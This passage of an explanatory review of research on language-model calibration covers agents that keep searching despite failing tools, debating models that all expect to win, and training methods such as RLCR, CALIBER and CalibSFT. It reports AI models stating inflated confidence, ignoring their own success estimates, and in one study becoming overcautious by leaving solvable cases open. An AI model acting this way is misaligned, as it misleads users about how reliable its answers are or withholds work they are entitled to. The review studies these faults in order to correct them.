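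The agents recognised 97% to 100% of a failing tool's results as useless, but most of them kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents each answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one of them by choice. When the researchers forced it to answer, it got 114 right.

Agents that stop late could still be responding to the evidence. To check, the researchers compared decisions made at the same step by agents that had seen only useless results and agents that had seen a useful one. If useless results make an agent give up, it should stop more often when it has seen nothing else. The four open models instead stopped 2 to 11 points less often. Some of that difference is reasonable, since an agent with a useful result may have enough to answer. But a further analysis separated the effect of having a useful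 result from the effect of accumulating useless ones, and found that each extra useless result made the smaller models slightly less likely to stop.

More information in the prompt changed when the agents stopped, but mostly didn't make stopping depend on the evidence. When the prompt gave the action limit, the smaller models usually answered on the last action. Doubling the limit from eight actions to sixteen delayed those answers to the sixteenth action without increasing success. Only an outside program that forced an answer after five useless results reliably made stopping depend on the evidence. With that program, average success across several patterns of tool failure rose by about 3 to 10 points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5.

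Whether forcing an answer helps depends on the penalty for a wrong one. Haiku gave 114 right answers and 170 wrong ones when forced, so forcing it to answer beats giving no answer only if the penalty is less than about 0.67 points. With the 3-point penalty from the fault example, Haiku would do much better to stop searching and report that the tool had failed.

Better calibration alone might not fix this behaviour, because agents may not act on their own estimates. The researchers also asked the agents how likely they were to succeed if they answered at once and if they continued. Llama 3.1 8B's estimates favoured answering at 595 decision points, but it answered at only 32 of them.

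Agents can act on their estimated chances of success when the choice is explicit. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models accepted or declined roughly rationally given the chances of success they stated, but they overestimated those chances and so accepted too many contracts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and came to accept about half the contracts, the right proportion. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its expected profit stayed near zero.

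The contracts stated the payoffs and required a decision each time, whereas a search agent can continue without deciding to. That may explain the different results, though the models and tasks also differ.

### Do agents know how a task is going?

An agent that tracks its chance of success could stop a failing attempt or ask for help. Debates provide a simple check on such estimates because one side wins and the other loses, so the two sides' confidence should average 50% throughout. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 three-round debates among ten models and had each side privately bet on its chance of winning after every speech. They then repeated this with each model debating a copy of itself.

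| Debate | Opening | Rebuttal | Final speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Copies told that their chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides' final bets were 75% or more. Each side bet before seeing the other's latest speech, so both could have had good reasons for optimism in a particular debate, and Prasad and Nguyen go too far in calling this logically impossible. But good reasons can't explain an average of 83.3%. The prompt also described the bets as dollar amounts, so some models may have reported a stake instead of a probability. The debates had a fixed length, but an agent that can choose when to stop could stop too soon if its confidence rises simply because it has written more.

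Coding agents show a different pattern. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* had a separate copy of each model estimate the chance of success on 100 software tasks at three points during the work and again after seeing the finished patch (the proposed code change).

| Model | 25% done | 50% done | 75% done | Finished patch | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
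| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

Estimates fell during the work, but by similar amounts for attempts that succeeded and attempts that failed. At the 75% point, AUROC was 0.53 for GPT, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.52 for Claude, so the falling estimates were little help in deciding which attempts to abandon. Confidence then jumped when the copy saw the finished patch. This may be because the patch looked plausible, but the prompt also changed at that stage. Asking the copy to look for bugs lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude.

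On another set of software tasks, Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. They asked the agent doing the task rather than a separate copy, so a bias towards its own work could explain the difference between the two studies, which also used different models.

Training can make these estimates more accurate. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, used reinforcement learning to reward an agent when the confidence it stated at each step matched the final outcome. On simulated household tasks, ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent mainly learned which tasks it tends to fail, and was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Its confidence could therefore help decide whether to start a task or ask for help, but would be less useful for deciding whether to abandon an attempt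 and try again.

Hathidara also found that long attempts can make such predictions look better than they are. On recorded attempts in two environments, a formula using only the step number and output length had AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.86, compared with 0.68 and 0.72 for the trained agent's confidence. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) suggests reading confidence from an agent's activations instead, which it claims are far more reliable than the agent's text.

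### Training models to know when to stop

Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, trained models directly on the decision to stop. Their goal is to maximize the expected discounted reward

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma^{t}\, r(x, y_t)\bigr]$$

where $t$ is the step at which the model stops, $r(x, y_t)$ is the reward for the answer at that point, and $\gamma$ is a discount for delay.

For medical diagnosis, they simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient and measured how often a separate diagnostic model would be right after each answer. When an answer raised the diagnostic model's success rate by at least 50 percentage points, they labelled the conversation up to that point "terminate". They then replaced the last question and answer with a pair that left the success rate below 30%, and labelled that version "continue". The two conversations are otherwise the same, so a model trained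 on them has to learn which information matters and can't rely on the length of the conversation. GPT-4o also wrote a reason for each decision.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B on these examples. The resulting CaRT model stopped at better moments than a fixed rule that asked the same number of questions on average. The original model and one with ordinary fine-tuning did little or no better than that rule. The latter had mostly learned to stop as the conversation got longer. On skin conditions, which were not in the training set, CaRT still beat the fixed rule, but by less. On the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, a version trained to stop its own reasoning was more accurate than the model it was trained from and used fewer tokens.

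The pairs seem to matter more than the written reasons. In a test of whether a conversation contained enough information, the original model was right 57% of the time, the model trained on pairs alone 85%, and the model trained on both pairs and reasons 66%. Liu and colleagues argue that the reasons improve the model's internal representations, because a new classifier trained on its activations scored 77% with the reasons and 65% without them. The classifier was tested on only about 31 conversations, so the difference could be chance.

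CaRT doesn't need the model to state a calibrated confidence. When the researchers also trained models to predict the chance of a correct diagnosis, simpler versions improved slightly but the full version didn't. The labels show when one particular diagnostic model has enough information, so they may be wrong for a stronger or weaker model.

Bi and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on example investigations. Before training, removing the grounds for a conclusion reduced how often the model closed a case by 6 percentage points relative to the control. After training, the reduction was 26 points. The share of answers that overstated the evidence fell from 97% to 35%. But the model also became too cautious, closing only 45% of the cases it should have closed.

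Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the choice of whether to close a case raised that figure to 81%, while the share of undetermined cases the model left open fell from 94% to 85%. The average of the two rates rose from 69% to 83%. A rule based only on which organization supplied the case also scores 83%, because some organizations rarely determine a cause. Within each organization's cases, where that rule scores 50%, the model improved from 60% to 74%, so it had learned more than the shortcut. But although more of its decisions were right, they depended less on the evidence than before the training.

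## Does reinforcement learning reliably fix overconfidence?

Reinforcement learning can reduce overconfidence or increase it, depending on the reward. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, models often become almost completely certain of every answer. If the reward also penalizes inaccurate confidence, stated confidence becomes much more accurate on questions like those in the training set. It improves less on other kinds of question, and the trained models remain badly overconfident on hard factual questions.

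A reliable fix should lower expected calibration error (ECE) without reducing discrimination or accuracy, because a model that always states the same confidence can have a very low ECE. The fix should also work out of distribution, on kinds of question that differ from those used in training, because chatbot users won't keep to the training topics.

### When only correctness counts

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the base model Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA using standard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which ignores confidence. Each question comes with several paragraphs of text, two of which contain the facts needed for the answer. The researchers removed one of those two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer from incomplete evidence.

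On test questions with both paragraphs present, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. Calibration improved only because the model got more answers right. Its average confidence (accuracy plus ECE) rose from about 93% to 100%, and AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50. On six other question sets, where accuracy hardly changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

Finlay and colleagues got a similar result when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.9% and ECE barely changed (0.208 to 0.211), but AUROC fell from 0.644 to 0.502, so the model's confidence no longer helped identify its errors. Before this training, its average confidence was about 97% on mathematics and 78% on GPQA's science questions. Afterwards it was close to 100% on both, although only 39% of the GPQA answers were right.

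The damage isn't always this severe. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports the same kind of training on Qwen3 8B, which was already a reasoning model. AUROC barely changed, going from 0.72 to 0.73 on mathematics and from 0.66 to 0.64 on other subjects. ECE fell slightly on mathematics but rose from 0.47 to 0.52 on other subjects.

It is unclear why a reward that ignores confidence should raise it. If right answers tend to come with higher stated confidence, rewarding them also rewards high confidence. But Damani and colleagues' model stated no confidence during RLVR training. The researchers asked for it afterwards, by adding a sentence to the end of each response, and the model's stated confidence was still close to 100%.

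### Adding a penalty for inaccurate confidence

Damani and colleagues' own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts the Brier penalty from the usual reward. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The reward gives one point for a correct answer, then subtracts the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 20%, the scores are 0.36 and −0.04. The point for correctness matters because a model rewarded only for calibration could avoid any penalty by deliberately giving wrong answers with 0% confidence.

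After answering, a model trained with RLCR writes a short analysis of what might be wrong and then states its confidence. On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced ECE to 0.03 and raised AUROC to 0.69. Its accuracy was 62.1%, about a point below RLVR's. Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose only to 0.09. When they asked the RLVR model to write a similar analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

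The table shows RLCR results from the three studies. The first two rows are from Damani and colleagues, the next two from Finlay and colleagues, and the last from the Qwen3 8B study. Each arrow runs from the result before reinforcement learning to the result after it.

| Model and training questions | ECE, similar questions | ECE, other question sets | AUROC, other sets | Accuracy, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
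| Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA | 0.53 → 0.03 | 0.40 → 0.21 | 0.54 → 0.68 | 53% → 56% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 0.39 → 0.10 | 0.45 → 0.25 | 0.53 → 0.60 | 48% → 51% |
| Cohere 7B, mathematics | 0.21 → 0.09 | 0.47 → 0.29 | 0.65 → 0.69 | 35% → 36% |
| Cohere 30B, mathematics | 0.14 → 0.03 | 0.48 → 0.24 | 0.60 → 0.70 | 37% → 35% |
| Qwen3 8B, mathematics | 0.34 → 0.14 | 0.47 → 0.31 | 0.66 → 0.69 | 45% → 44% |

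(The figures for other sets in the two Cohere rows are averages of three separate results.)

RLCR reduced ECE by more than half in every row on questions similar to those used in training. On other question sets it reduced ECE by between a third and a half, to 0.21–0.31. Discrimination also improved in all five rows, so the models did more than lower their confidence uniformly. The absolute figures depend on which question sets the researchers chose, but the improvement is consistent enough to show that some of what the models learned applies beyond the training topics.

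Average accuracy held up fairly well, but RLCR lowered the Cohere 30B model's accuracy on GPQA from 54.0% to 42.8%, while RLVR raised it to 59.9%. The test has only 198 questions, but the model answered each one twelve times with the options in different orders, so an 11-point fall is unlikely to be chance. Finlay and colleagues don't explain the fall. None of the other calibration methods they tried lowered this model's GPQA accuracy below its starting level, so something may have gone wrong in that run.

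Damani and colleagues found another accuracy loss when they tried to improve the analyses. Before reinforcement learning on mathematics, they trained the model on 500 examples with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. On other question sets, this version had the best calibration, with an ECE of 0.18, but its accuracy was 43.8%, compared with 47.8% for the untrained model. They suggest that the extra stage made the model forget some of what it knew.

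A model's confidence in different answers to one question should total no more than 100%. With RLCR, the totals were close to that on HotpotQA but exceeded it on other question sets, though by less than with RLVR. A model trained with RLCR may therefore still give high confidence to two contradictory answers.

### CALIBER and its two confidence reports

CALIBER, the method that Finlay and colleagues developed at Cohere Labs, sets separate targets for the confidence a model reports before reasoning and the confidence it reports after answering. If a model solves a problem in 20 of 32 rollouts, the target for the first report is 62.5% in all 32. The target for the second is 100% in the 20 correct rollouts and 0% in the other 12.

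The full reward adds two calibration terms to the rewards for a right answer and a valid format:

$$R = c + f + \bigl[1 - (p_{\text{pre}} - \bar{c})^2\bigr] + \bigl[1 - (p_{\text{post}} - c)^2\bigr]$$

Here $f$ is 1 if the format is valid, $\bar{c}$ is the share of rollouts that are right, and $p_{\text{pre}}$ and $p_{\text{post}}$ are the two reports.

When the researchers applied all these rewards from the start, the first report collapsed to a handful of values. If all 32 rollouts begin with "80%", they all receive the same reward for it, so comparing them can't teach the model that 60% would have been better. The researchers therefore began with a warm-up stage that rewarded only the first report and the format, until the reports varied enough to learn from. This stage took 400 of the 500 training steps for the 7B model and 100 for the 30B model.

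In one example, the 7B model had to work out how many people each flu patient infects if 196 people have the disease after two rounds. It began with 80% confidence. It then set up the wrong equation, got about 13.5 where the question required a whole number, and guessed 14. Its second report was 30%. (The right answer is 13.)

To compare three earlier methods fairly, Finlay and colleagues used simplified versions of them to train models on the same data. In COREA, the model states its confidence after answering and is trained to match the success rate over all rollouts. CoCA uses the same target, but the model states its confidence before answering. In DCPO, the model states its confidence after answering, and the target is the average of the success rate and the individual result. The table shows the results on 1,000 mathematics problems similar to those in the training set.

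| Method | 7B ECE | 7B AUROC | 30B ECE | 30B AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.208 | 0.644 | 0.137 | 0.609 |
| RLVR | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| COREA, simplified | 0.079 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.787 |
| CoCA, simplified | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| DCPO, simplified | 0.059 | 0.780 | 0.027 | 0.811 |
| CALIBER (second report) | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

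CALIBER was clearly the best-calibrated method at 7B. At 30B, four of the five calibration methods had an ECE between 0.022 and 0.029, and differences that small mean little. CALIBER's accuracy was 0.9 points below RLVR's at 7B and 1.6 points below at 30B. The researchers saved a version of each model every 100 steps and picked the best one using the same 1,000 problems they used for evaluation, so the ECE figures for the trained models are probably slightly too low.

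The simplified CoCA at 30B is a clear example of low ECE without useful confidence. Its accuracy and ECE on the four tests imply an average confidence of about 80%, whether it was right 83% of the time, as on mathematics, or 5%, as on SimpleQA. Its AUROC was also close to 0.5, so it was evidently stating nearly the same confidence every time. That confidence was close to its accuracy on mathematics, where ECE was 0.023, but far above its accuracy on SimpleQA, where ECE was 0.756.

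This result shouldn't count against the original CoCA, which applies the calibration reward only to the words that state the confidence. The simplified version adds all the rewards together and has no warm-up stage, so it is exposed to the same collapse that Finlay and colleagues saw in their own first report. In the Qwen3 8B study, which kept CoCA's original way of assigning rewards, its AUROC on mathematics was 0.81. (The prompt there seems to ask for confidence after the answer, which may also have helped.)

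### Does CALIBER carry over to new subjects?

Finlay and colleagues tested the same trained models on science and general knowledge without any further selection. The accuracy column is for CALIBER.

| Model and question set | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE, RLVR | ECE, best other method | ECE, CALIBER | AUROC, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GPQA | 38% | 0.419 | 0.609 | 0.127 | 0.093 | 0.585 |
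| 7B, TriviaQA | 63% | 0.276 | 0.317 | 0.121 | 0.082 | 0.809 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 5% | 0.720 | 0.789 | 0.464 | 0.296 | 0.669 |
| 30B, GPQA | 58% | 0.248 | 0.400 | 0.090 | 0.025 | 0.731 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 57% | 0.298 | 0.418 | 0.119 | 0.111 | 0.857 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 5% | 0.887 | 0.942 | 0.374 | 0.399 | 0.673 |

CALIBER training greatly reduced the models' ECE on all six tests without a real loss of accuracy or discrimination on any of them. This result is the strongest evidence in these studies that trained calibration can transfer.

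Two of the results are less impressive than their ECE suggests. On GPQA, CALIBER lowered the 7B model's confidence but made it no better at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC was 0.584 before training and 0.585 after). Stating 38% confidence for each of the same answers would have given a Brier score of 0.236, slightly better than CALIBER's 0.246. On SimpleQA, the trained models still averaged about 35% confidence at 7B and 45% at 30B, though only one answer in twenty was right.

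Finlay and colleagues argue that CALIBER transfers well because each report has the right target. To test this, they swapped the targets, making the individual result the target for the first report and the success rate the target for the second. On mathematics the swap made little difference to the 7B model, whose ECE was 0.024 with the targets swapped and 0.028 without. On the other subjects the swapped version was worse calibrated in all six comparisons. The swapped version of the 30B model had an ECE of 0.143 on GPQA, 0.256 on TriviaQA and 0.536 on SimpleQA.

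However, the swap also changed how long the second report, the one in the tables, was trained. In the 7B model, CALIBER trained only the first report for the first 400 steps, which left 100 steps for the second. The swapped run trained the second report for all 500. CALIBER's confidence on other subjects might have stayed more accurate simply because the model spent less time learning to match its confidence to mathematics problems. This is less of a concern at 30B, where CALIBER trained the second report for 400 steps and still did much better than the swapped run.

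The researchers suggest that the first report helps by making the model judge a question's difficulty before it starts reasoning. That could be true of the 7B model, whose first report averaged about 75% on mathematics and 37% on SimpleQA. But the 30B model's first report averaged 93% on mathematics, 89% on GPQA and 88% on SimpleQA, and on the last two it was nearly the same for right and wrong answers. Even on mathematics it was about 11 points too high. So in the model that the swap harmed most, the first report contained almost no information about difficulty. Training a version that states the first report but earns no reward for it would show whether the target for that report matters.

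### Why training stalls when confidence starts out bunched

The collapse that made CALIBER's warm-up necessary is one case of a wider problem. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what a model already does at least occasionally. The Qwen3 8B study tested three open reasoning models on mathematics problems before any calibration training. Fewer than 5% of their responses stated confidence below 50%, even though many of the answers were wrong.

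The researchers treat stating a confidence as choosing from a list of values. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model states value $i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for doing so, and $J$ the average expected reward over all the values. Training changes the model's raw score for that value, $\eta_i$, in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

The factor $\pi_i$ weakens the push towards values the model rarely states. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model states 95% confidence in 98 of 100 attempts and 40% in the other two. With the Brier penalty as the reward, the push towards 40% is about 0.006. If the model stated each value half the time, the push would be about 0.076, some 13 times stronger. The better value becomes easier to learn as the model uses it more, so a long enough run might correct the overconfidence, but the runs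 in this study lasted only 160 steps.

RLCR's results on Qwen3 8B are consistent with this explanation. After training, the model's accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500 problems, but its average confidence was less than 10 points lower. It mostly stated the same few high confidence values on both.

CalibSFT, the method the study proposes, spreads out the model's confidence values before reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each training problem 50 times. A program then replaces the confidence in each response with the average of the share of the 50 answers that are right and that response's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a problem 40% of the time, its right answers get a confidence of 70% and its wrong ones 20%. Because 61% of these targets would be 0 or 1, the researchers draw the same number of responses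 for each confidence value. They fine-tune the model on the resulting 34,900 examples, using the confidence from all the responses but the reasoning only from the correct ones, so that the model doesn't learn to imitate its mistakes.

They then applied five reinforcement-learning methods, each with and without CalibSFT, and tested them on eight mathematics datasets and eight others, mostly factual questions and reading comprehension. Rewarding Doubt, which Bani-Harouni and colleagues introduced in 2025, differs from the other four in its order of training. It first trains the model to solve problems through ordinary RLVR, then trains only the model's confidence, with a logarithmic scoring rule, a proper scoring rule that penalizes near-certain wrong answers more heavily than the Brier score does. C3RL expresses confidence as a whole number from 0 to 9. In the table, each arrow runs from the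 result without CalibSFT to the result with it.

| Method | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.145 → 0.086 | 0.312 → 0.182 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.169 → 0.143 | 0.240 → 0.189 | 0.70 → 0.74 |
| CoCA | 0.200 → 0.185 | 0.241 → 0.189 | 0.67 → 0.71 |
| DCPO | 0.122 → 0.104 | 0.324 → 0.173 | 0.68 → 0.73 |
| C3RL | 0.281 → 0.144 | 0.480 → 0.174 | 0.62 → 0.63 |

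ECE fell and AUROC rose for every method on both groups of questions, and average accuracy rose by just over a point. The researchers repeated the RLCR and DCPO runs with three random seeds and got nearly the same figures. The improvement also appeared in a small Gemma 4 model.

Without CalibSFT, the methods' ranking on mathematics did not reliably predict their ranking on other subjects. DCPO had the lowest ECE of the five on mathematics but the second highest on other subjects. Rewarding Doubt ranked third on mathematics but transferred best, with less than half of RLVR's ECE on other subjects. A developer who picks a method by its results on the training topic may therefore pick one that does worse than the alternatives on other topics.

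An ECE of 0.17 to 0.19 on other subjects is still high, and as with CALIBER, calibration was worst on the hardest factual questions. RLCR with CalibSFT had an ECE of 0.32 on PopQA and 0.36 on WebQuestions, where it was right about a fifth to a quarter of the time.

The accuracy averages again obscure a large drop on one benchmark. On LiveBench Reasoning, a set of logic and reasoning tasks, Qwen3 8B scored 53% before reinforcement learning on mathematics and between 26% and 33% after it, depending on the method. RLVR did as badly as the calibration methods, so the calibration rewards don't seem to be responsible. CalibSFT recovered part of the loss, raising scores to between 38% and 45%, but the model was still worse at these tasks than before training.

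### Is the wider range of values responsible?

CalibSFT gives the model extra training on the same problems as well as a wider range of confidence values, and either could explain the gains. The researchers compared balanced targets with unbalanced ones before reinforcement learning. The balanced version used far more of the confidence scale, but the two had similar calibration, and the unbalanced one had slightly higher AUROC (0.82 against 0.80). However, the wider range is supposed to help during reinforcement learning, so testing that explanation properly would require running the same reinforcement learning on both versions.

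The study's figures also conflict on whether ordinary calibration training improves discrimination. During training, the AUROC of RLCR, CoCA and DCPO fell from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. But in the final benchmark results, all three had a higher AUROC than the starting model, and RLCR's rose from 0.72 to 0.82 on mathematics.

The choice of questions may explain the conflict. The training procedure for these three methods discards problems that the model always or never solves. If the training curves come from the remaining problems, they mostly measure whether the model can tell a good attempt from a bad one at a problem of medium difficulty. The benchmarks also include very easy and very hard problems, so a model can get a high AUROC on them just by recognising which problems are hard. This would mean that the training improved the models' ability to judge difficulty more than their ability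 to detect their own mistakes. Hathidara found much the same in an agent trained on household tasks.

CalibSFT on its own can make a model underconfident. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3 8B was right 94% of the time and had an ECE of 0.03. CalibSFT alone left its accuracy unchanged but raised its ECE to 0.31, which must be nearly all underconfidence. RLCR then brought the ECE back down to 0.03. CalibSFT is therefore a starting point for reinforcement learning, and a developer who stopped there would have a model that was underconfident on easy questions.

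### What the trained confidence is good for

The most practical test in these studies measures how many answers a user could accept automatically. CalibSFT graded the answers to half of the questions and used those grades to choose a confidence threshold that would keep the error rate among accepted answers below a fixed limit, with 95% statistical confidence. It then applied the threshold to the other half.

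With errors on mathematics limited to 10%, a user could accept 31% of the answers from RLCR alone and 63% if CalibSFT came first. A perfect ranking of right answers above wrong ones would have allowed 82%. On other subjects, none of the five methods alone had a confidence threshold that guaranteed even a 20% error limit, so the user could accept nothing. With CalibSFT first, the user could accept 17% to 23% of the answers, compared with 55% for a perfect ranking. The researchers set the threshold for these subjects using graded answers from the same subjects, so a user who relied on the mathematics threshold would have no guarantee of staying within the limit.

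The confidence a model is trained to state can also help choose among its own answers. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and took a vote, weighting each answer by its stated confidence. This was more accurate than an ordinary majority vote.

In both cases, a separate program reads the confidence and makes the decision. None of the three studies lets the trained model choose between answering and abstaining, so they don't show whether training a model to state accurate confidence also makes it more careful. It might not, since many of the search agents described earlier kept searching when answering was the better choice by their own estimates. One could test this by letting a model abstain, before and after RLCR, with several penalties for wrong answers. If the training affects its decisions, the trained model should abstain more often as the penalty rises, and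 mainly on questions it is likely to get wrong.

The range of models and tasks is also narrow. The largest model in the three studies has 30 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models are likely to have, and the developers' reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense examined contained no calibration results that could fill the gap. All the questions in the studies have short answers that a program or another language model can check. A long answer may contain dozens of claims, each with its own chance of being right, and a single confidence score can't show which ones to doubt. LoVeC, another recent method, uses reinforcement learning to train confidence in long answers. The CalibSFT paper uses LoVeC's scoring rubric in one comparison, but only on mathematics problems.

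## Do other kinds of training or correction work better?

Some alternatives to reinforcement learning give better estimates of whether an answer is right, especially on unfamiliar subjects, but none has yet been shown to improve a language model's own decisions. Supervised training changes the model itself. Steering the model, or showing it its own answer as if the user had supplied it, changes only the confidence it reports. Rescaling, measuring agreement among samples and using a separate estimator change only the confidence score that an outside system reads, so chatbot users don't benefit unless the developer displays it.

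### Training on confidence targets

In supervised confidence training, researchers work out how confident the model should be in an answer and train it to state that confidence. If a model solves a problem in 6 of 10 attempts, a training example can pair one of its answers with "60%".

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trace the study of stated confidence to Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), who fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence on arithmetic problems. The target was the model's success rate on each type of problem. The model stayed moderately calibrated on new types of arithmetic, though this is a much smaller change than moving from mathematics to history.

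Supervised training avoids the problem that stalls reinforcement learning when a model nearly always states high confidence, because a training example supplies the right value directly. If $\pi_i$ is the probability that the model states the target value and $\eta_i$ is its raw score for that value, the push towards it is

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_i}{\partial \eta_i} = 1 - \pi_i$$

The push is strongest for values the model rarely states, which is why CalibSFT uses supervised examples before reinforcement learning.

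Ordinary fine-tuning gives no credit for a near miss, so when the target is 60%, it treats 59% as no better than 5%. ConfTuner (2025) instead trains with a proper scoring rule. The Brier score, for example, penalizes near misses only slightly. Its expected penalty is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true success rate, so one right-or-wrong label per answer is enough for training. ADVICE (2026) uses fine-tuning to correct a different fault, in which the model's stated confidence depends too little on which answer it gave.

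The targets also become wrong if later training changes the model's accuracy, because they are based on answers sampled before that training.

### Steering the number a model states

Miao and Ungar argue that models contain the information they need for accurate confidence but fail to express it. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They sampled 50 answers to each question and trained a linear probe to predict, from the model's activations before it answered, what share would be correct. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem.

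Each probe picks out a direction in the activations. The cosine similarity between the two directions, which would be 1 if they were identical and 0 if they were perpendicular, stayed below 0.04 at every layer of Qwen. Random directions in such a large space are also nearly perpendicular, so removing one signal and checking whether the other remains is a better test. When Miao and Ungar removed the ten directions that best predicted stated confidence, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% of its explanatory power.

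The separation depends partly on the method. Miao and Ungar also compared the average difference between high- and low-confidence activations with the difference between high- and low-accuracy activations. The similarity reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt asked it to rate its confidence and then solve the problem. They call this reversal "reasoning contamination". But they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the reversal seems to come from asking the model to do both tasks.

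Their correction tries to make the model's stated confidence on each question match the accuracy probe's prediction. While the model states its confidence, a program adds a multiple of the stated-confidence direction to its activations. If the probe predicts 40%, the program uses the multiple that made ratings average 40% on a separate set of questions. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE) on mathematics problems. SteerConf, the comparison method, combines ratings from cautious and confident prompts.

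| Model | Stated confidence | SteerConf | Steered confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.463 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.195 | 0.107 |

Steering reduced ECE by a factor of 3 to 11, but each ECE after steering is based on the average of 50 confidence ratings per question, while a user would normally see one. The comparison also leaves out the accuracy probe's own prediction, which a developer could display without steering the model.

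Miao and Ungar conclude that overconfidence comes from how models report the information in their activations, not from flaws in that information. That conclusion seems too strong, because the accuracy probe explained only about 55% of the variation in success on test questions. Better reporting couldn't explain the rest unless the activations contained information that the probe missed.

They report calibration gains only on mathematics, though the steering direction they found there also changed stated confidence on three other question sets. On MMLU, increasing the steering strength raised Llama's average stated confidence from 4% to 76%, but Qwen's only from 58% to 69%. This shows that steering can change confidence on other subjects, but not that the accuracy probe would choose the right amount of steering. The method also requires access to the model's activations while it runs, which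 users of commercial models don't normally have.

### Rescaling can't improve the ranking

Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by a constant $T$ before converting them to probabilities. Researchers choose $T$ using a sample of graded answers. For a single confidence value $p$, the corrected value $p'$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{1}{T}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Take the model from the first worked example, which was right on 42 of 60 answers at 95% confidence and 24 of 40 at 70%. With $T = 3$, 95% becomes 73% and 70% becomes 57%. ECE falls from 0.19 to 0.03, but AUROC stays at 0.55. If a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one before the correction, it still does, and a wrong answer that ranked higher also stays there. The same is true of any correction that always turns a higher confidence into a higher one, including Platt scaling. (With three or more options,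 dividing all the option scores by $T$ can reorder some questions, but it adds no evidence about which answers are right.)

Temperature scaling takes little compute and can work with a small graded sample, because it fits only one constant. It can fail badly when the difficulty of the questions changes. On the science questions in SciQ, the models that Michael and colleagues tested averaged 91% confidence and were right 96% of the time. Applying $T = 3$ would lower a stated 91% to 68%, making slightly underconfident models very underconfident.

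### Agreement among samples

Ranking answers better by their chance of being correct requires new information, and repeated sampling can supply some. Suppose a model states 95% confidence on two problems. Over ten runs, it gives the same answer nine times on one problem but only five times on the other. Using the agreement rate as the confidence gives 90% and 50%. Rescaling the stated confidences could not separate the two problems, because both start at 95%.

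*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) used agreement among ten sampled answers per question as a measure of confidence for Qwen3 8B after reinforcement learning on mathematics. On factual questions, agreement separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other method tested, with an AUROC of 0.739. But agreement averaged 63% when only 31% of the answers were right, because the model often repeated its mistakes. Rescaling agreement using a graded sample of factual questions could bring the average in line with accuracy without changing how the answers are ranked.

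Measuring agreement between samples requires no graded answers or access to the model's internals, but it is slower. Ten samples took 3.2 seconds per question, compared with 0.37 for one. Ni and colleagues also needed another language model to group the free-form answers by meaning.

### A separate estimator

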